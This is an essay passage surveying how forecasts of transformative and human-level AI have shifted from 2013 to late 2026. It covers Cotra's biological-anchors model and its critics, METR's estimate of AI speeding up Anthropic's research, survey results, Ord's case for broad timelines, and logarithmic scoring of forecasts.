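Ruling out the five years that had passed by September 2020 moves the median of Muehlhauser's equal-tailed 10–120 curve to 2053, almost exactly Cotra's, though her target was not quite the same as his. But that curve gives about 30% by 2036, twice what Cotra reported. The version with a thinner early tail gives 16%, but its median is in the 2070s. So compared with Muehlhauser's curve, her model mainly narrowed the forecast on the early side. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, criticised this narrowness. He thought the model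 was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

### How Cotra's forecast moved

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that in 2020 she had put the probability of transformative AI at roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She now gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The biggest reason for the change was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She had come to think AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to systems that could automate the rest of science.

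Readers noticed that these numbers imply a yearly chance of transformative AI of nearly 4% just before 2040 and only 1% afterwards. Cotra replied that the boom in spending could not last. If it had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s or 2050s, she argued, budgets would have little room left to grow, so progress would slow.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the same feedback to the model itself in 2023, letting AI speed up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Crox's updated inputs, Davidson's model gives 2030.

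By 2026 Cotra was working at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, so her forecasts no longer came from inside Open Philanthropy. In January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that AI would beat the world's leading expert in every field by then. In the 2020 model, the chance of transformative AI becoming affordable by 2028 was only about 5%.

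She soon found parts of this too cautious. She had expected that by December the best AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A model released in February already managed about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her guess to over 100 hours. In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think this meant she should automatically raise the odds of the extreme outcomes, because she had picked milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

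### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that biological quantities are no guide to what a very different kind of machine needs, and that unpredictable new methods matter more than steady gains in efficiency. Alexander, in *Bio Anchors* (2022), found these the most persuasive of Yudkowsky's points but noted that they mostly add uncertainty. But Yudkowsky had concluded that Cotra's dates were too late, because a new method could make AI much easier to build at any time.

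Carl Shulman, another AI forecaster, defended compute in the comments as a better guide to progress than the number of researchers. He argued that the compute available to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that no amount of compute would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3.

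Chess shows how both can be right. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reported that winning the 1995 computer chess championship would have taken about 50 times less spending on compute with modern algorithms, and well over 1,000 times less with modern hardware. Hardware therefore did more to reduce the spending needed to play at the 1995 level, but reaching the 2015 level required better software, because the old programs cannot play that well however much compute they get. A compute forecast works only while researchers keep finding methods that can use the extra compute.

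Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard, but defended the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The model is better suited to the modest task of bounding timelines than to giving a median date. Five years later, Alexander judged that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared, and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050 either way, because people would find better methods if current ones were too slow, and Alexander thought that reasoning was basically correct.

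### Did long timelines misdirect the money?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that a median timeline of 30 years or more and a chance of AI ruin below 10% had in effect controlled Open Philanthropy's grants. He invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong. He thought that conceding a 10% chance by 2036 was no defence, and compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship calmly announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within the week, while someone else is trying to fill the lifeboats.

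One commenter, whose research group Open Philanthropy had funded, agreed that the description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020 was fair, but doubted that those beliefs had much effect on technical grants. Funders usually concentrate on scenarios where AI comes early, because those are easier to influence. The commenter also remembered asking a staff member for an opinion and getting no answer, because the staff member didn't want grantees to adopt the funder's views.

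Another pointed out that in 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, and had written that this was important to giving the cause such high priority. Open Philanthropy also published more than one forecast. Davidson's 2021 model, which used little information about how AI actually works, gave considerably later dates than Cotra's. By December 2021, he had the core of his faster 2023 model in a spreadsheet.

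Karnofsky also replied, conceding that his 2021 forecasts might count as bad timelines. He had given transformative AI a 10% or greater chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, but now gave it more than 50% by about 2031. He denied, however, that bad forecasts meant bad decisions. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent much time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and more spending.

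Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that researchers who know their funder expects a long wait and a survivable outcome will write papers that fit those expectations, and that such papers can do net harm. Settling the matter would require sorting the grants by the timeline they assumed, which neither side did. The replies show that Open Philanthropy acted on the possibility of early AI despite its late median forecast, but not that it did enough.

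Another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky's own dates were better. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky answered that his reply to Cotra had really been "You don't know, I don't know", and that he had called her timelines too long only because she would want to know the direction of the error. That is close to Muehlhauser's 2013 position, but leans towards early dates.

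## How the essay and the case for wide uncertainty have aged

Muehlhauser's essay named eight events that could speed AI up or slow it down. By the end of 2026 one of them, a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI, had clearly happened. In 2015 Muehlhauser wrote that it may have been under way while he was writing the essay. He cited Russell's estimate that industry had probably invested more in AI over the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

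Sales have since grown fast enough to keep the cycle going, in which revenue pays for more compute and companies use the compute to train better models to sell. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, tracked the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

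Moore's law has slowed but not ended, and the slowdown did little to hold AI back. On Crox's figures, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year. The classic pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, is only about 1.4-fold a year. If chips had stopped improving and nothing else had changed, effective compute would still have grown about 7.6-fold a year, because most of the growth came from bigger budgets and better algorithms.

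People have expressed reluctance to proceed, but the work has not yet slowed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and he urged AI companies to slow down. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic itself was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

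The other five events have had little visible effect. Society has not collapsed, neuroscientists have not found the brain's algorithms for general intelligence, and neither human enhancement nor quantum computing has noticeably sped up AI research. It is harder to judge whether easy discoveries are running out, because each improvement may be getting harder to find even as researchers with more help and more compute find them faster. The list did not include AI speeding up its own development, which is now a main reason for expecting early dates.

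### What almost nobody expected from neural networks

Muehlhauser treated software as the bottleneck and expected it to advance in jumps. Instead, companies made neural networks much larger and trained them on far more data, and the networks gained abilities that nobody knew how to program.

In 2015 Muehlhauser still thought largely in terms of missing parts. He described setting a lower bound on the wait by listing what an AI would need, such as hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to combine logic with statistical learning, and then guessing how long those parts would take to develop. He relied partly on this reasoning when he correctly predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. But the method can be badly wrong when a single technique, given more compute, supplies several of the parts at once.

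In 2014 it struck Aaronson that someone could build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying this, supposed they had a good reason, and didn't pursue the idea. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, commented under Aaronson's 2023 post that learning theory had seemed to rule out such progress by any method in the foreseeable future. As far as Belkin could tell at the time, radically new methods might have taken 100 or even 1,000 years.

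People who extended the hardware trend did better. Aaronson named Kurzweil as one of the few who had predicted what happened, though he had found Kurzweil's dates too absurdly precise to come from any sound method. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, thought Kurzweil's reasoning was thin but acknowledged that Kurzweil had a better record than he did. Even when a trend is too weak to give a date for AI, it can be decent evidence that AI is not many centuries away.

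In his post, Aaronson reassessed his 2009 remark that AI might take thousands of years. He had thought he was being radically uncertain, since he knew of no trend that reliably led to human-level AI by any particular time. In hindsight, he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He concluded that "one must never use radical ignorance as an excuse" for guessing, in practice, that everything will stay much the same.

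He had also said that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", so that he didn't know even the order of magnitude of the wait. Taken literally, that is a much less sceptical position than "thousands of years". Suppose the wait is between 10 and 10,000 years and each tenfold stretch is equally likely. Then, for t in that range,

P(wait < t) = log₁₀(t ÷ 10) ÷ 3

which gives a 16% chance within 30 years and a 33% chance within 100. This forecast narrowly satisfies both of the essay's bounds, and it would have justified some safety research in 2009. Aaronson went wrong when he summed it up with a figure near the top of the range.

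### What AI could do by late 2026

Whether human-level AI has already arrived depends partly on how one defines it. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems should count as AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *Broad Timelines* for Forethought, would set a slightly higher standard but agrees that the question is now debatable. He compares the situation to that of hikers climbing into a cloud, who could see its edge clearly from the valley but can't tell exactly when they entered it.

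Software tasks are easier to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel how long the best horizon at 80% reliability would be at the end of the year. The best was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

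METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed forecasters' minds more than any other evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

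A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that it implies a far larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Let a be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and c the growth rate of training compute, so that overall progress runs at a + c. If overall progress becomes r times as fast while c stays the same, algorithms must be improving

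r + (r − 1) × c ÷ a

times as fast. With r = 2 and a equal to c, that is three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, output rises only with the square root of labour, so three times the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra settled on roughly ten, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. If researchers who work that much faster then build AI that speeds them up further, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

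This chain of reasoning is very sensitive to its first number. According to Lorica, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. If a still equals c and AI caused the whole acceleration, a speed-up of 1.1 implies only about 1.4 times the labour, a speed-up of 1.4 implies about 3 times, and a speed-up of 2.9 implies about 23 times. The low end would hardly change anyone's timeline. Much of the data also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may provide little evidence about messier work.

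### How far forecasts have moved

The average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. Ord describes the site's current estimate as still very broad.

Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers who had presented at the main AI conferences in 2022 and again in 2023, and the expected wait for HLMI shrank by about 30% between the two surveys. Their definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of the full automation of labour by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close, since machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. Better sampling cannot remove this gap, because the same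 survey produced both answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a different and demanding milestone. A commercial AI system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, for no more than five times the cost. Most of the panel also had to agree that this had happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance of reaching the milestone before 2100. Assuming it is reached, the median expert's forecast had a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a median date of 2047.

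The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone does not arrive this century. Including it gives about a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall 50% date in the late 2050s, though this calculation combines medians from separate questions. The panel also answered before METR's November assessment, and progress on the time horizon was already faster than the panel had forecast.

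*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that people who publish their own timelines moved their forecasts to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and mostly to later ones in 2025. Everyone in the collection who updated between January and April 2026 moved to earlier dates again.

The best-documented case is the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

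METR's assessment moved them much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, sometime in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

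### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord treats the disagreement as evidence for wide uncertainty. A forecaster who names a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that some equally well-informed person understands the question better, but between equals this happens about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. He therefore recommends a broad distribution to anyone planning around AI.

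His second reason is that many of these people, even those known for early dates, have broad distributions themselves. When Ord wrote, earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

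Ord suggests that one could do a lot worse than to mix several experts' distributions together. A mixture is wider than its parts whenever the experts disagree, because

variance of the mixture = average variance of the parts + variance of their means

If three forecasters centre on 2030, 2040 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, the mixture of their forecasts has a standard deviation of nearly 10 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

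| Forecast | What has to arrive | 50% date | Stated spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 80% intervals from years to centuries |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 |
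| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI by his definition | 2038 | 80%: about 2029 to 2126 |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the rows describe different events. Combining them as forecasts of a single event would give a distribution that is too wide. But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because in 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, all forecast when AI could replace 99% of existing fully remote jobs, and their medians were very different.

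Someone with broad timelines in 2026 can also be confident that transformative AI is less than 30 years away, a confidence the essay argued against in 2013, and still be very unsure of the decade. A smooth curve through Ord's three figures puts about 70% of the probability before 2056, and Kokotajlo's distribution puts close to 90% there.

### The case for a narrow, early range

Amodei is the clearest opponent of broad timelines. In early 2025 he said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, he left 5% for the years after 2030, where Ord puts most of his probability.

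An insider might reasonably reject Ord's premise that the forecasters are equals. Amodei sees data from unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. As an example of how much outsiders can miss, Brinsa notes that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, while in the private version of the same report it gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought people inside the companies had been warning of this speed-up for some time, and that anyone surprised by METR's result had made a mistake beforehand.

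But access to the hidden evidence has not produced certainty. METR's team saw it and reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain how to put it together. The *AI 2027* team, after its large shift, still leaves at least a 35% chance that AI surpassing top experts will not arrive before 2028. Its August forecast also shows the risk of narrow ranges in general. The team studies little else and used a detailed model, yet it gave less than a 4% chance to what it now believes had happened by November.

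The recent evidence therefore justifies moving a good deal of probability into the next few years, but not yet leaving almost none for the 2030s and beyond. That would require confidence that the acceleration will continue, that it extends to work without clear answers, and that no shortage of compute or deliberate slowdown will interrupt it. The first of these has some support, but only for the coming year, for which METR found no obvious bottleneck.

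### How to score a wide forecast

Another objection is that broad timelines are hard to prove wrong. Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI includes 2030, 2060 and 2110. A forecast that fits so many outcomes can look like a way to avoid making one.

Wide uncertainty still affects decisions. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which is roughly how long a book takes to have an effect. Even if its arrival would make a book useless, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value, so the risk of being too late is a weak reason not to write it. Someone who shared Amodei's view would probably not start writing.

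Whether a 2013 forecast was reasonable depends on the evidence available in 2013. The date when human-level AI arrives reveals only part of that evidence, so it cannot show on its own whether the forecast was reasonable. A sound forecast could have given human-level AI by 2028 only a 10% chance, even if it does arrive by then, and someone who picked 2028 by rolling dice could turn out to be right.

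A scoring rule can nevertheless compare forecasts fairly over many questions. The logarithmic rule gives each forecaster

score = log₂ p

where p is the probability they gave to what happened. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. Forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they really believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating their doubt.

Suppose that in 2013 one forecaster spreads probability evenly over the next hundred years, 1% on each. Another puts 90% evenly on the twenty years from 2031 to 2050 and 10% evenly on the other eighty, which is 4.5% a year inside the window and 0.125% a year outside it. Under a base-2 logarithmic scoring rule, the narrow forecast scores 2.2 points higher if AI arrives in 2040, and the wide forecast scores 3 points higher if it arrives in 2028. Over many such questions, the narrow forecaster comes out ahead if the event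 falls inside the window more than 58% of the time, even though they claimed 90%. The rule penalizes overconfidence, but it also lowers the wide forecaster's score for spreading probability over more years than necessary.

Forecasters can also be scored before HLMI arrives. The curve that fits Muehlhauser's 10–120 years with equal tails gave a 17% chance of HLMI by the end of 2026. If it has not arrived by then, that forecast loses 0.27 points, while one that gave 60% loses 1.3. Questions about nearer events provide more tests, such as how long a task an AI can complete by December or how fast a company's models are improving. If AI really had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, the *AI 2027* team's August model lost at least 4.6 points on that question, and a wider forecast would have lost less.
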